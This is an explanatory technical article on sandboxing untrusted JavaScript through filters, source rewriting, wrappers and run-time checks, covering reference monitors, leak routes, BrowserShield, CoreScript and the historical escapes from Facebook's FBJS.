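# Containing untrusted code by mediated access and source rewriting

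## Untrusted code, privileged calls and the ways to mediate them

Many programs run code that their owners did not write and have no reason to trust. A news site runs scripts from advertising networks, a social network runs applications uploaded by outside developers, an automation service runs snippets written by its customers, and the software around an AI agent runs programs the agent writes. The program that runs such code is the host, and the code is the guest. A guest is untrusted code if it may be hostile or if an attacker may have influenced it.

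The host and guest often share a process and its memory, so the guest may be able to call functions that read private files, send data, change a page or spend money. A call to such a function is a privileged call. Mediation means routing every privileged call through trusted code that can check it, change it or refuse it.

Most of the early cases came from web pages, because pages mix code from many suppliers. *JavaScript Sandboxing* (Van Acker and Sabelfeld, 2016) cites a 2012 measurement in which 88.45 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites included third-party JavaScript. Even an honest supplier can be compromised. In September 2014 attackers broke into the server that distributes jQuery, a library then used on about 60 percent of the top million sites. They did not alter the library, but they could have done so for every site that loaded it from that server. Browsers keep one site's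 code away from another site's data, but a script included in a page runs with all of that page's rights, wherever the script came from.

A page can put untrusted code in an iframe, a separate document inside the page. This is slower and makes it hard for the code and the page to interact, so Facebook, Yahoo and Google all tried containing the code within JavaScript instead.

### A log that the guest may write but not read

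Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), use an example small enough to carry through everything that follows. A host keeps a log in an array. A guest may append entries to it and must never read it. The host therefore keeps the array to itself and gives the guest an object with a single method:

```
var log = [];
var api = { push: function (x) { log.push(x); } };
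```

Suppose the host also loads the guest so that `api` is the only host variable the guest can name. The policy then depends entirely on whether the guest can ever obtain a reference to the array itself, because any code with that reference can read, overwrite or empty the array.

The two lines are correct under some conditions, but adding one method that stores an entry at a position the guest chooses is enough to expose the whole array.

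The attacker writes all of the guest's code. Van Acker and Sabelfeld use the term "gadget attacker" for somebody who can get a site to include a gadget but cannot intercept traffic between the site and its visitors. But the host receives the guest's source before it runs, so it can inspect or change it, and the host's own set-up code runs first. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly add a second guest in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers* (2009), since a page may carry an honest application next to a malicious one. In their model, the attack succeeds if the malicious guest reads or modifies sensitive properties of the host or of the honest guest.

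### Anderson's three demands

The standard for judging such a mechanism dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called the threat the malicious user, someone who already has legitimate access and programs the machine to get more. As a defence, the study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do.

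Anderson required any mechanism that plays this role to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson says more bluntly that it must be small enough to be proved correct.

For the log, the first demand means that the guest cannot replace `api.push` or anything it relies on. The second means that the guest has no other way to reach the array. The third means that someone must be able to read the wrapper and everything it depends on, and establish that the wrapper works for every possible guest. Those dependencies include the rules of the programming language, which in JavaScript cause most of the problems.

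Anderson concluded from the second demand that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other demands too. The Honeywell 635 computer confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but its operating system, GCOS III, ran mostly with that check switched off, even while doing input and output for a user. All of GCOS III was therefore part of the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to verify. All the code that must be correct for containment to hold is now called the trusted base.

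By this standard, failed attacks are weak evidence that a system is secure. Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers cannot break a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown, though no such team had failed at the time. In *ADsafety* (2011), Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues applied the same standard to web sandboxes. They argued that users of a sandbox should be given a precise definition of safety and a proof that covers all possible guest programs.

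### The parts of JavaScript that matter for containment

A JavaScript object is a table of named properties. Arrays and functions are objects too. Code can name a property in three ways:

- `x`, a bare name. The language looks for it in the current function, then in the enclosing ones, and finally among the global variables.
- `o.x`, where the name stands in the source text after the dot.
- `o[e]`, where `e` is any expression. The program computes `e`, converts the result to a string, and uses that string as the name.

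Maffeis and colleagues used a formal semantics of the language standard that browsers followed in the 2000s to show that these are the only three forms of explicit access. A mechanism that has to cover every reference needs such a complete list, because without one its designers can't know whether they have missed a form of access.

Objects inherit from other objects, their prototypes. When a program uses a property that an object lacks, the language looks in the object's prototype, then in that object's prototype, and so on. Every array gets its `push` method from a shared object, `Array.prototype`. This object is one of the built-ins, the objects and functions that the language supplies to every program, and by default any code on the page can change them. The guest can therefore defeat the two-line log by replacing `Array.prototype.push` with a function of its own. When the host calls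 `log.push(x)`, it runs the guest's function and passes it the log, because inside a method the keyword `this` refers to the object before the dot. The wrapper contains no mistake, but it depends on a method that the guest can replace.

The global object holds all global variables. In a browser it is the window, which gives access to everything on the page, so a guest that obtains it has escaped containment. In older JavaScript, a function called on its own, as `f()` rather than `obj.f()`, received the global object as `this`. Four built-in methods (`valueOf` on objects; `concat`, `sort` and `reverse` on arrays) could also return it. Strict mode, added to the standard in December 2009, closed these particular routes.

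JavaScript also converts values implicitly. To evaluate `"a" + o`, it calls the `toString` method on `o` to get a string. If `o` came from the guest, the attacker may have written that method, so a line of host code that appears to join two strings can run the attacker's code. The expression `o[e]` converts `e` in the same way, and a `toString` method can return a different result each time it is called.

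The last item is `eval`, which takes a string and runs it as a program. The built-in `Function` does much the same, and browsers add other ways to run strings as code, such as timers that accept them. This can defeat inspection. Van Acker and Sabelfeld describe a program that reads a line from the user, computes a cryptographic hash of it, and passes the line to `eval` only if the hash matches a stored value. Since reversing the hash is impractical, no tool can work out in advance which code the program will accept.

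### Filter, rewriting and wrapper

Maffeis and colleagues distinguish three techniques, which differ in what they change and when they act.

A filter examines the guest's source once, before the guest loads, and accepts or rejects it. Code that passes runs at full speed and behaves exactly as its author intended. But a filter also rejects harmless programs, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, classifies security policies by the mechanisms that can enforce them. A check that must finish before the program starts can exactly enforce only those policies that an algorithm can decide from the program text. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever use a certain property name, so a safe filter has to reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Maffeis and colleagues had earlier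 built a provably safe subset of JavaScript by filtering alone. It banned `this`, along with the identifiers `valueOf`, `sort`, `reverse` and `concat`, and they conceded that it was far too restrictive to replace the subset Facebook was using.

Source rewriting also happens before the guest loads, but it inserts checks that act later, on real values. A rewriter can turn `o[e]` into

```
o[check(e)]
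```

where `check` is a trusted function that returns the name if it is acceptable and a useless name otherwise. The guest keeps a construct that a filter would have had to ban. In return it runs more slowly, and it may behave differently from the original when a check refuses something. The slowdown depends on how much the rewriter touches. SafeScript, a system that rewrites every variable statement, made basic operations such as adding one to a variable about 6.4 times slower, and in a larger benchmark the factor was 64, according to Van Acker and Sabelfeld's survey.

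A wrapper is a trusted function or object that stands in for a sensitive one and limits its use, as `api.push` does for the log. It changes the guest's environment but not its source code. Maffeis and colleagues wrap `valueOf` by saving the original method and installing a substitute, which calls the original and returns null whenever the result would be the global object. Host code that keeps a direct reference to the original is unaffected. However, the host must find every function that needs a wrapper and install the wrappers before any guest code runs, and each wrapper must remain safe for any arguments and any order of calls.

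If any of the three techniques is missing, the others are no longer tamper-proof. An inserted check such as `check` needs its own variables, and a guest that could assign to them could disable it. In the design by Maffeis and colleagues, the names of all such variables begin with a dollar sign. The filter rejects any guest that contains a name starting with a dollar sign, and the inserted check refuses any computed name that starts with one. The wrappers also keep their saved originals under dollar names.

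Their proof of isolation covers this combination, but it holds only if the host's list of protected names contains none of the property names that the language itself accesses implicitly, such as `toString`, `valueOf`, `length` and `constructor`. Checks on explicit accesses cannot stop implicit ones.

### Which names to refuse, and when to look at them

A sandbox design involves two largely independent choices, which discussions often conflate. The first is whether to use a blacklist, which forbids only what it names, or an allowlist, which permits only what it names. The second is whether to check the source text before the code runs or the actual values while it runs.

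Take a host that tries to protect the log with a blacklist and a text search. It rejects every guest whose source contains the word `log`. In the code above `log` is a global variable, and therefore also a property of the window, so a guest that can name the window can write:

```
window["lo" + "g"]
```

The forbidden word does not appear in that line because the program builds it by joining two strings, after the search has finished. Politz and colleagues make the same point with a different property, and the method works with any name. A longer blacklist does not help, since the attacker can split the word at another place or build it from character codes. An allowlist of words does not solve this by itself either, because the assembled name is still absent from the text. The host has to ban the form `o[e]` or check the value of `e` at run time.

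Run-time checks do not fix the weakness of blacklists. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth (2010), in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets*, examined the approach of three advertising sandboxes, ADsafe, Dojo Secure and Jacaranda, which all blacklisted known dangerous properties. Web pages often add their own methods to the built-in prototypes, under names the blacklists' writers could not have known, and every object a guest creates inherits those methods. The problem affected a third of the top US sites in the study. A personal reference page, wal.sh's *JavaScript Security*, records an October 2026 run in which a guest could still reach `Function` through a method the host had added to a prototype. The run used a current version of Node, the main system for running JavaScript outside browsers.

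| | Examine the source text | Examine the value at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklist | Misses assembled names and names nobody thought to list | Stops assembled names that are on the list; misses unlisted ones |
| Allowlist | Stops unlisted names in the text; misses assembled ones unless the filter also bans `o[e]` | Stops both, at the cost of a check on each access and of honest code that breaks |

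An allowlist fails more safely than a blacklist. When the page gains a new method, the guest cannot use it until somebody approves it, and developers will complain if they need it. Maffeis and colleagues present their design with a blacklist but note that it is easy to convert to an allowlist.

Object capabilities mostly do away with lists of names. An object capability is a reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it, so code without the reference has no access to the resource. The function `api.push` is a capability to append to the array, whereas a reference to the array itself allows every operation on it. Taly and colleagues describe such a sandbox as a loader that starts the guest with only a chosen set of capabilities. This works only if the language gives code no other way to obtain references. JavaScript in the 2000s did not meet this condition, because code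 could also obtain them through shared built-ins and the many routes to the global object.

### Ten leak routes

A leak route is a way for guest code to reach, or learn from, something the mediation was meant to protect. Ten leak routes account for the failures in systems of this kind.

1. Computed names: the guest assembles a forbidden name while it runs, as in the line above.
2. Unlisted paths to the same object: the checks guard one reference to the log and a second one leads there too. Any element of a web page, for example, leads to its document, from there to the window, and so to every global variable.
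3. Implicit calls: an ordinary operator in host code, such as a plus sign, runs a `toString` method that the attacker wrote.
4. Code generated at run time: `eval`, `Function` or a timer turns a string into a program that no filter has examined.
5. A value that changes between check and use: an object converts to a harmless name during the check and to a forbidden one during the access.
6. A library that hands out a raw reference: a trusted method returns the log array itself, or passes it to a function that the guest supplied.
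7. Altered built-ins: the guest replaces a shared method such as `push`, and the host's own code then runs the replacement.
8. Language features the checker does not model: many older browsers let a function read its caller's arguments, so a host that passed a secret to one of its own functions could lose it as soon as that function called the guest.
9. Misuse of a permitted call: the guest floods the log, or fills it with false entries, using nothing except `api.push`.
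10. Side channels: if appending takes longer as the log grows, a guest with a clock can estimate how much the log contains.

Better control over references would close the first eight, but not the misuse of a permitted call, where the guest does only what the host allowed. In *Information-flow security for JavaScript and its APIs*, Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld (2016) give the example of a third-party loan calculator, which needs the user's financial details to work. Once it has them, access control no longer governs where they go. They propose information-flow control, which tracks how a program uses sensitive data after receiving it.

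Taly and colleagues address what the capability literature calls the overt confinement problem. Their tool establishes that no sequence of calls to the interface gives the guest a direct reference to a protected object. It doesn't rule out side channels, since an interface can pass this test even if its response time depends on the contents of the log.

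## BrowserShield and rewriting at run time

Static rewriting, which happens once before the guest loads, misses any code that the guest creates later. A script on a web page can create code with `eval` and `Function`, or with `document.write`, which inserts text into the page as it loads. If the text contains a script element, the browser runs that script, which may write another.

Checking each string for script tags as the page writes it doesn't help much, because a tag can be split between strings. *JavaScript Instrumentation for Browser Security* (Yu, Chander and colleagues, 2007) describes a page that writes `<scr` in one call and `ipt>` in the next. Neither string contains a script tag, but the browser reads them together as `<script>`.

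A host can ban the constructs that create code. Maffeis and colleagues banned `eval` and `Function` because a safe replacement would have to parse, filter and rewrite its argument, and proving that replacement correct would have made their analysis much harder. They could point to a study in which few small web applications used `eval`. A system that has to accept ordinary web pages can instead use dynamic rewriting, in which a copy of the rewriter is sent with the page and rewrites each new piece of code just before it runs.

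*BrowserShield* (Reis, Dunagan and colleagues, 2006) describes a prototype that works this way. Its purpose was narrower than general containment, as it was meant to block attacks on known browser flaws until users installed the patches. Companies often tested patches before installing them, and home users put off the restart that a patch required. Meanwhile, attackers studied the patches to learn which flaws they repaired. The guest is therefore the whole page, with every script on it, and the browser needs protection from it. Knies points out in a Microsoft Research article about the project, also titled *BrowserShield*, that no algorithm can recognise every such attack in advance.

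### One script through both stages

The following script tries to empty the log from the earlier example. Setting an array's `length` to zero deletes its entries.

```
<script>
  var s = "lo" + "g.length = 0";
  eval(s);
</script>
```

The first stage takes place at a company's firewall, as the page passes through on its way to the browser. BrowserShield parses the HTML, inserts a reference to its own library ahead of everything else, and turns the text of each script into a string:

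```
<script src="bshield.js"></script>
...
<script>
  eval(bshield.translate(
    "var s = \"lo\" + \"g.length = 0\"; eval(s);"));
</script>
```

The firewall does not need to parse any JavaScript for this. If a script is in a separate file, the firewall changes the file's address so that the script arrives through a proxy, which wraps it in the same way.

The second stage runs in the browser. The library has loaded by the time the browser reaches the script, and `bshield.translate` parses the string and returns a new program:

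```
var s = "lo" + "g.length = 0";
bshield.isEval(bshield.func = eval)
  ? eval(bshield.translate(s))
  : bshield.invokeFunc(bshield.func, s);
```

The first line is unchanged. The call now begins with a test of which function is about to run. The test looks at the function itself, so a script that copies `eval` to a variable called `f` and then calls `f(s)` gets the same treatment. If the function is `eval`, its argument goes through `translate` first. By then the two halves of the string have been joined, and the rewriter sees `log.length = 0`, which it turns into:

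```
bshield.propWrite(log, "length", 0);
```

The trusted function `propWrite` receives the object, the property name and the new value, and a policy can then refuse the write. The call to the real `eval` has to stay in the guest's code because `eval` runs a string with the local variables and `this` of the place where it is called. If `invokeFunc` made the call, the string would run with the library's local variables and `this` instead.

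The same two stages handle other ways of creating code. BrowserShield translates the code argument of `Function` before it creates the function. When a script passes text to `document.write` or assigns it to an element's `innerHTML`, the library applies the first stage to that text, which wraps any scripts in it for the second stage. BrowserShield therefore rewrites generated scripts and any further scripts they generate, to any depth.

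Methods that insert HTML need wrappers as well. BrowserShield puts a wrapper on each object when a script first creates or uses it. A central table of all such methods would hold references to every object the page had ever created, and the browser could never free their memory. An original method called from inside its wrapper would receive the wrong `this`, so the wrapper puts the original back on the object during the call. While the unprotected method is in place, the library has to redirect any recursive call or read of the property to the wrapper.

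The library shares a namespace with the scripts it checks, so a page could try to overwrite `bshield`. The rewriter adds an underscore to that name wherever it occurs in a script, and `propRead` and `propWrite` do the same when a script computes the name. Before any page script runs, the library saves private references to the browser functions that its checks depend on. It also keeps each script's original source and returns it when a script reads its own code.

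### Policies as functions

A policy is a JavaScript function that the library calls at a chosen point: when the page contains a certain tag, or when a script reads or writes a property, calls a function or creates an object. The example in the paper concerns a flaw that Microsoft patched in December 2004. Internet Explorer overran a buffer if the `name` and `src` attributes of a frame were both too long. A shortened version of the policy, with 255 standing in for the true limit, is:

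```
function (tag) {
  var n = tag.attrs["name"] || "", s = tag.attrs["src"] || "";
  if (n.length > 255 && s.length > 255) {
    tag.attrs = [];     // remove the dangerous attributes
    return false;       // report an attack
  }
  return true;
}
```

The policy's author registers it for the three tags that trigger the flaw. The policy then applies to every such tag, including tags that scripts create later. If the function detects an attack, BrowserShield stops drawing the page and notifies the user. The policies are separate from the rewriter, so an administrator can respond to a new flaw by sending one function to the firewall. Knies also reports a plan for a browser toolbar that would protect users against flaws that have no patch yet.

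Reis and colleagues mention third-party advertisements as another application, with the publisher of a page running the rewriter. That is much closer to containing a guest within a host page, and Van Acker and Sabelfeld agree that the machinery would be sufficient, given suitable policies. The defaults would matter more in that setting, however. The system in effect works from a blacklist, so a function runs if nobody has written a check for it. Reis and colleagues propose adding a policy whenever someone discovers an undocumented function that can alter the page.

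### Coverage and cost

Eight of Microsoft's 29 critical security bulletins in 2005 concerned Internet Explorer, and they covered 19 flaws. Reis and colleagues found that BrowserShield could block all 12 flaws in how the browser processed HTML, scripts and add-ons. Two of the three flaws in network requests needed both BrowserShield and a network filter, and the filter could handle the third alone. Antivirus software already covered the remaining four, which involved images and other files. Adding BrowserShield to the existing tools raised the number of patches they could replace from one to all eight.

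Most of that result comes from analysing the design. The team tested three flaws in practice, one of them from 2004. They built pages that crashed an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer, and BrowserShield stopped the crashes.

The team sampled 250 of the million addresses that users of Microsoft's search engine clicked on most, and the BrowserShield prototype displayed only 70 of them correctly. The team blamed gaps in the implementation, such as bugs in the JavaScript parser. All the speed measurements for whole pages come from those 70, which may well have been simpler than the pages that failed.

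For single operations, the team compared the running time of rewritten code with that of the original:

| Operation | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- |
| Adding two variables and assigning the result to a third | 1.00 |
| Joining strings with a plus sign | 1.00 |
| Calling an empty function | 44.8 |
| Joining strings with the `concat` method | 61.9 |
| Writing a property, `x.a = b` | 342 |
| `eval` of a simple assignment | 47.3 |
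| `eval` of a short loop that does little work | 136 |
| `eval` of a short loop that does a lot of work | 1.34 |
| Swapping two images on the page | 1.07 |

In the original measurements of BrowserShield, assigning to a variable takes no extra time, because the rewriter leaves it unchanged, while assigning to a property is more than 300 times slower. Maffeis and colleagues therefore overgeneralized when they wrote that common operations such as assignment become a hundred times slower. Van Acker and Sabelfeld give the maximum slowdown as 136, which matches one of the `eval` tests but overlooks the property write. They may have taken their figure from the 2007 journal version.

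Slow operations matter less when a script spends most of its time waiting for the browser. Swapping two images takes two property writes, but the total time rose only from 26.7 to 28.5 milliseconds. Whole pages took 1.7 seconds longer on average. The ten slowest pages went from 3.9 to 10.2 seconds, and translation in the browser accounted for 2.8 of the additional 6.3 seconds. Most of the translation time was spent parsing JavaScript with a parser also written in JavaScript. At the firewall, processor use rose from 15.0 to 18.3 percent.

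### CoreScript and its proof

BrowserShield came without a proof that its rewriting is complete. Yu and colleagues proved this for a similar method, but only in CoreScript, a much smaller language they designed. In CoreScript, a document is a tree with scripts at some of its nodes. Running a script replaces its node with whatever the script writes, which may include new scripts.

Only two of the rewriting rules make substantive changes to the source. One replaces `act(A)`, which represents a security-relevant action such as opening a window or reading a cookie, with `check(A)`. The other replaces `write(E)`, which inserts a new piece of document, with `instr(E)`. At run time, `instr(E)` evaluates `E`, rewrites the resulting document and then inserts it.

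A policy in this system has a memory. Yu and colleagues represent it as an automaton with a function δ. Given the current state q and a requested action A, the function returns the next state and the action that will take place instead:

δ(q, A) = (q′, A′)

One policy lets a script load any address until it reads a cookie. After that, loading an address at another domain requires the user's consent. A policy is consistent if it accepts its own replacements, meaning that δ(q, A′) = (q′, A′) whenever δ(q, A) = (q′, A′).

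Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about consistent policies. The first, soundness, is that a rewritten program never performs a sequence of actions that violates the policy. The proof starts from the fact that rewritten code contains no `act` or `write`. Running the code cannot introduce them, because `instr`, the only instruction that produces new code, rewrites that code first. Every action therefore passes through `check`. The second theorem, transparency, is that a program whose actions already satisfy the policy behaves the same after rewriting.

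CoreScript's simplifications remove many of the problems of real JavaScript. It has no objects, which are the source of computed property names, implicit `toString` calls and replaceable built-in methods, so Yu and colleagues seem optimistic in treating objects as a separate matter that would add no difficulty. CoreScript also has no `innerHTML` and no event handlers, which are scripts that a page attaches to clicks and other events. A `write` in CoreScript always inserts a complete piece of document, so a script tag cannot be split across calls. For real pages, Yu and colleagues suggest separating the output of different calls with invisible markers so that the browser can't join the fragments.

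The theorems also treat `check` and `instr` as instructions of the language, which no script can redefine. In the prototype they were ordinary JavaScript functions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious script might overwrite them. Yu and colleagues injected cookie-stealing scripts into vulnerable sites, and the prototype raised warnings, but they did not measure speed. A later prototype by Kikuchi, Yu and colleagues (2008) ran in several browsers, including Safari on the iPhone.

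### Open routes and the trusted base

Run-time rewriting prevents the guest from using generated code to bypass the checks, provided the rewriter handles every function that turns text into code. It also handles computed names. A second path to a protected object is of little use to the guest, since BrowserShield identifies objects by what they are rather than by the expression used to reach them. Its saved references protect its checks against altered built-ins.

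Implicit calls are harder to control because they do not appear in the source, so the rewriter has nothing to replace. If the guest wrote the function being called implicitly, the rewriter has at least processed its body. Reis and colleagues do not discuss property names that change between check and use, which later defeated the run-time checks in Facebook's FBJS. Policies that keep state, such as the cookie policy, can limit some misuse of permitted calls, but they don't track where the data goes. Timing also remains unresolved, and Reis and colleagues exempt it from their goal that pages should not be able to detect any difference.

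Rewriting at run time adds code that has to be correct. BrowserShield's firewall component had 2,679 lines, mostly for parsing HTML, and its library had 3,493, about half of them for parsing HTML or JavaScript. Each policy adds more code, and Maffeis and colleagues object that nobody has a systematic way to establish that such functions are correct. Reis and colleagues call the total small compared with a browser. But the browser is still needed to run the rewritten code, and Yu and colleagues offer no strong guarantee if it runs that code incorrectly.

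The parsers are a particular risk because they must read every page exactly as the browser does. Browsers repair malformed HTML, and if the browser finds a script where BrowserShield's parser finds plain text, that script runs unchecked. Reis and colleagues matched Internet Explorer's behaviour by trial and error, and said the problem would disappear if browsers let other programs use their parsers. Enforcing the policy in the browser avoids the need for a second parser. Yu and colleagues considered this more robust than their own prototype, and Meyerovich and Livshits did it in *CONSCRIPT* (2010). But every user then needs a modified browser, whereas BrowserShield needed only a change at the firewall.

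## Facebook's FBJS and the rewriting of property access

BrowserShield rewrote whole pages to protect the browser, whereas Facebook had to protect its own page from code written by outsiders. To do this, it used FBJS (Facebook JavaScript), which Laverdet (2007) presented in *Javascript on Facebook* as a way to make applications more interactive while protecting users' privacy. Version 1.0 came out in September 2007. By 2009 Facebook reported 200 million active users, any of whom could write an application.

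When somebody opened a profile that contained an application, Facebook's servers fetched the application from its publisher, checked and rewrote its scripts, and placed the result inside Facebook's page. These applications were meant to interact with the rest of the profile, so Facebook did not put them in iframes. An application that gained access to the page's `window` object could therefore read the page's cookie, alter the profile, interfere with other applications or hide the advertisements.

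### Renaming, a stand-in document and two checks

FBJS had the same syntax as JavaScript. Facebook's preprocessor changed a program as follows:

- It put a prefix unique to the application, such as `a12345_`, before every top-level name. Property names after a dot kept their form.
- It replaced `this` with `$FBJS.ref(this)`. The function `ref` returned null if `this` was the window.
- It replaced `o[e]` with `a12345_o[$FBJS.idx(e)]`. The function `idx` compared the computed name with a blacklist.
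- Where the source itself contained a forbidden property name, such as `constructor`, it substituted the useless name `__unknown__`.

The prefix kept the guest from reaching the page's `document` object, so Facebook supplied a library object called `a12345_document` that exposed only what Facebook allowed. Facebook also banned the `with` statement and replaced methods such as `valueOf` that could return the window.

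Suppose that the page keeps the log from the earlier example in a global variable, and that a guest tries to empty it:

```
var box = document.getElementById("score");
function me() { return this; }
var page = me();
var name = "lo" + "g";
page[name].length = 0;
```

By these rules the program becomes:

```
var a12345_box = a12345_document.getElementById("score");
function a12345_me() { return $FBJS.ref(this); }
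var a12345_page = a12345_me();
var a12345_name = "lo" + "g";
a12345_page[$FBJS.idx(a12345_name)].length = 0;
```

The first line now goes through the stand-in document. In the original, `me()` returns the window because the guest calls it as a plain function. In the new version, `ref` replaces the window with null, so the last line stops with an error because null has no properties.

Unless Facebook blacklisted the name `log`, `idx` allows it, and the array is safe only because the guest holds no object that has the array as a property. `idx` was meant to block names that are dangerous on objects the guest is allowed to hold. For example, every function has a `constructor` property that leads to `Function`, which the guest can use to create code that the preprocessor has never seen.

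### Checks that the guest could replace

In late 2008 the two checks were plain functions called `ref` and `idx`, without the `$FBJS` prefix. In *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly describe trying to prove that this version kept applications away from the window, and finding ways to reach it instead.

Two of these flaws were in Facebook's library. Both `htmlEncode`, a method the library added to all strings, and a method for sending live messages returned `this`. A guest could copy either method to a variable and call it without an object, and JavaScript would then set `this` to the window. The preprocessor inserted checks only into the guest's code, so nothing checked `this` inside the library.

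The other flaw switched the checks off. The language standard describes local variables as properties of internal objects, called scope objects, each linked to the one that encloses it. Programs normally can't get a reference to a scope object. But the standard has two corner cases in which a function receives one as `this`: when a `catch` block has caught the function and calls it, and when a named function expression calls itself. `ref` compared `this` only with the window, so it let scope objects through. The guest could then run

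```
scope.ref = function (x) { return x; };
```

JavaScript looks up a name starting from the innermost scope, so from then on, calls to `ref(this)` by rewritten code in that scope ran the guest's function, which returned the window unchanged.

Whether a guest could do this depended on the visitor's browser. Safari followed the standard in both corner cases. Firefox followed it only for the function that calls itself, and Opera and Chrome only for the `catch` block. Internet Explorer 7 followed it in neither case, so it was the only one of the five browsers where the attack failed.

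Facebook fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. It added a test for the window object to the library methods and moved the two checks into the object `$FBJS`. It also changed the preprocessor to stop guests from using that name, even as a property, so that `scope.$FBJS` became `a12345_scope.__unknown__`.

### From facts about the language to restrictions

Maffeis and colleagues argue that testing alone would not find such cases reliably in a language this complex. They had written a formal semantics for the third edition of the JavaScript standard, and its roughly 60 pages of rules define every step of every construct. They derived four facts from this semantics, each of which determined a part of their design.

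| Fact about the standard | What follows from it |
| --- | --- |
| Only `x`, `e.x` and `e1[e2]` name a property explicitly | A filter refuses forbidden names in the source; the rewriter puts a check into every `e1[e2]` |
| Implicit accesses use only array positions and eleven listed names | The host must not blacklist any of these |
| Only `eval` and `Function` turn strings into programs | The filter refuses `eval`, `Function` and `constructor` |
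| Only `this`, `valueOf`, `concat`, `sort` and `reverse` return the global object | The rewriter adds a test to `this`; wrappers replace the four methods |

No algorithm can decide in general which properties the language will access implicitly when it runs a given program. Maffeis and colleagues could therefore only list every name that might come up: `toString`, `toNumber`, `valueOf`, `length`, `prototype`, `constructor`, `message`, `arguments`, `Object`, `Array` and `RegExp`, along with the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. They then assume that all such implicit accesses are harmless. Guest code may not contain the name `constructor` or compute it, but the language may still access that property implicitly.

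Maffeis and colleagues compiled the list by hand, and one entry is wrong. Hopwood (2009), in the mailing-list thread *[Caja] Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, pointed out that the standard has no `toNumber` property. Brendan Eich, who designed JavaScript, replied that it was "just a mistake" and that he had already reported it after reading an older draft. Maffeis and colleagues nevertheless kept it in their later paper. The extra name does no harm, because it only stops hosts from blacklisting something that no built-in uses. If the list had missed a name, a host could have blacklisted it and relied on protection it didn't have.

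A filter can do a good deal with these facts on its own. Maffeis and colleagues had first defined two subsets of JavaScript that need no run-time checks. The larger one, called Jt, leaves out `eval`, `Function`, `constructor`, `o[e]` and the constructs that test for properties or loop over them. They proved that any property a Jt program accesses either appears by name in its text or is on the implicit list, assuming that the page has loaded no other functions for it to call. A text search for forbidden names, which fails for ordinary JavaScript, is therefore reliable for Jt. The programmer pays for this whenever an array is involved. Reading `a[n]` becomes

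```
a.slice(n, n + 1).pop()
```

and assigning `e` to that position becomes `a.splice(n, 1, e)`.

Facebook needed to rename variables to keep applications apart, but renaming is not safe in Jt. At the top level of a program, `this.x = 42` sets the variable `x`, because global variables are properties of the window. If a preprocessor renames the variable but not the property, the two no longer refer to the same value. The smaller subset, Js, therefore also drops `this`, `with`, and the four methods that can return the window. No expression in Js can produce a scope object, and Maffeis and colleagues proved that renaming the variables of a Js program does not change its behaviour, as long as the new names are unused and the built-in names stay the same.

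A study by Livshits and Guarnieri of 8,379 small web applications, cited by Maffeis and colleagues, indicates how many applications these bans would affect. `eval` occurred in 0.4 percent of those for Microsoft's Windows Live and 4.7 percent of those for Google's iGoogle, while `o[e]` occurred in 6.5 and 16.4 percent respectively. The study did not count how many of these applications the developers could have rewritten to avoid the banned constructs. Still, it gives some support for the later design, which bans `eval` but allows `o[e]` with a check.

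That design also admits `this`, which object-oriented programs can hardly do without. The rewriter replaces it with

```
(this == $g ? null : this)
```

where `$g` is a variable in which the host has saved the window. The wrappers for the four methods need a precaution as well. The wrapper for `valueOf` has to run the original method on the right object, and in JavaScript it does so through a method named `call`, which all functions share and which a guest could replace. The set-up code therefore attaches its own copy of `call` to the saved original before any guest runs.

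### A name that changed between check and use

In January 2009, Laverdet announced in *Try Out the New FBJS* that Facebook had rewritten FBJS from scratch and would release the new version in four to six weeks. Developers would be able to write `this.style.display = 'block'` instead of calling a special Facebook function. Maffeis and colleagues examined the version that was live in March, about when the new one was due.

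They were satisfied with `ref`, which by then did the same as their own test for the window and also wrapped page elements before the guest could use them. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*, give the following expression as equivalent to `idx`:

```
($ = e, ($ instanceof Object || $blacklist[$]) ? "bad" : $)
```

The comma makes JavaScript evaluate the two parts in order and return the second. The first part stores the value of `e` in the variable `$`. The second part gives the harmless name `"bad"` if that value is an object or has an entry in `$blacklist`, and otherwise gives the value itself. At the time, `$blacklist` had entries for the check's own two variables, `$` and `$blacklist`, and for `caller`, which in many browsers provides access to the function that called a given function. The preprocessor handled other names separately.

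Leave out the `instanceof` test for a moment. The guest can use the following object as a property name:

```
{ toString: function () {
    this.toString = function () { return "caller"; };
    return "good";
} }
```

To look up `$blacklist[$]`, JavaScript converts the object to a string by calling its `toString` method, which replaces itself with a different `toString` and returns `"good"`. The blacklist has no entry for `"good"`, so `idx` returns `$`, which still holds the object. The guest's access, `o[...]`, then converts the object again, gets `"caller"`, and reads the forbidden property. ADsafe's library had the same kind of flaw in a function that creates page elements.

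Facebook evidently knew of the danger, since the `instanceof` test was there to reject all objects before the first conversion. A given string or number always converts to the same name, so converting it twice is harmless. However, `instanceof` checks whether `Object.prototype` is in a value's prototype chain, not whether the value is an object. An object with no prototype therefore fails the test and passes through `idx` as if it were a string.

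Few such objects exist. One is `Object.prototype` itself, and in Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera the window also escaped the test, but guests could not reach either object. In Safari, scope objects also had no prototype. The 2008 repair had hidden the names of the checks from guests, but guests could still obtain scope objects because `ref` still blocked only the window. Maffeis and colleagues escaped from the sandbox in Safari by taking a scope object, giving it the two-faced `toString` method and using it as a property name.

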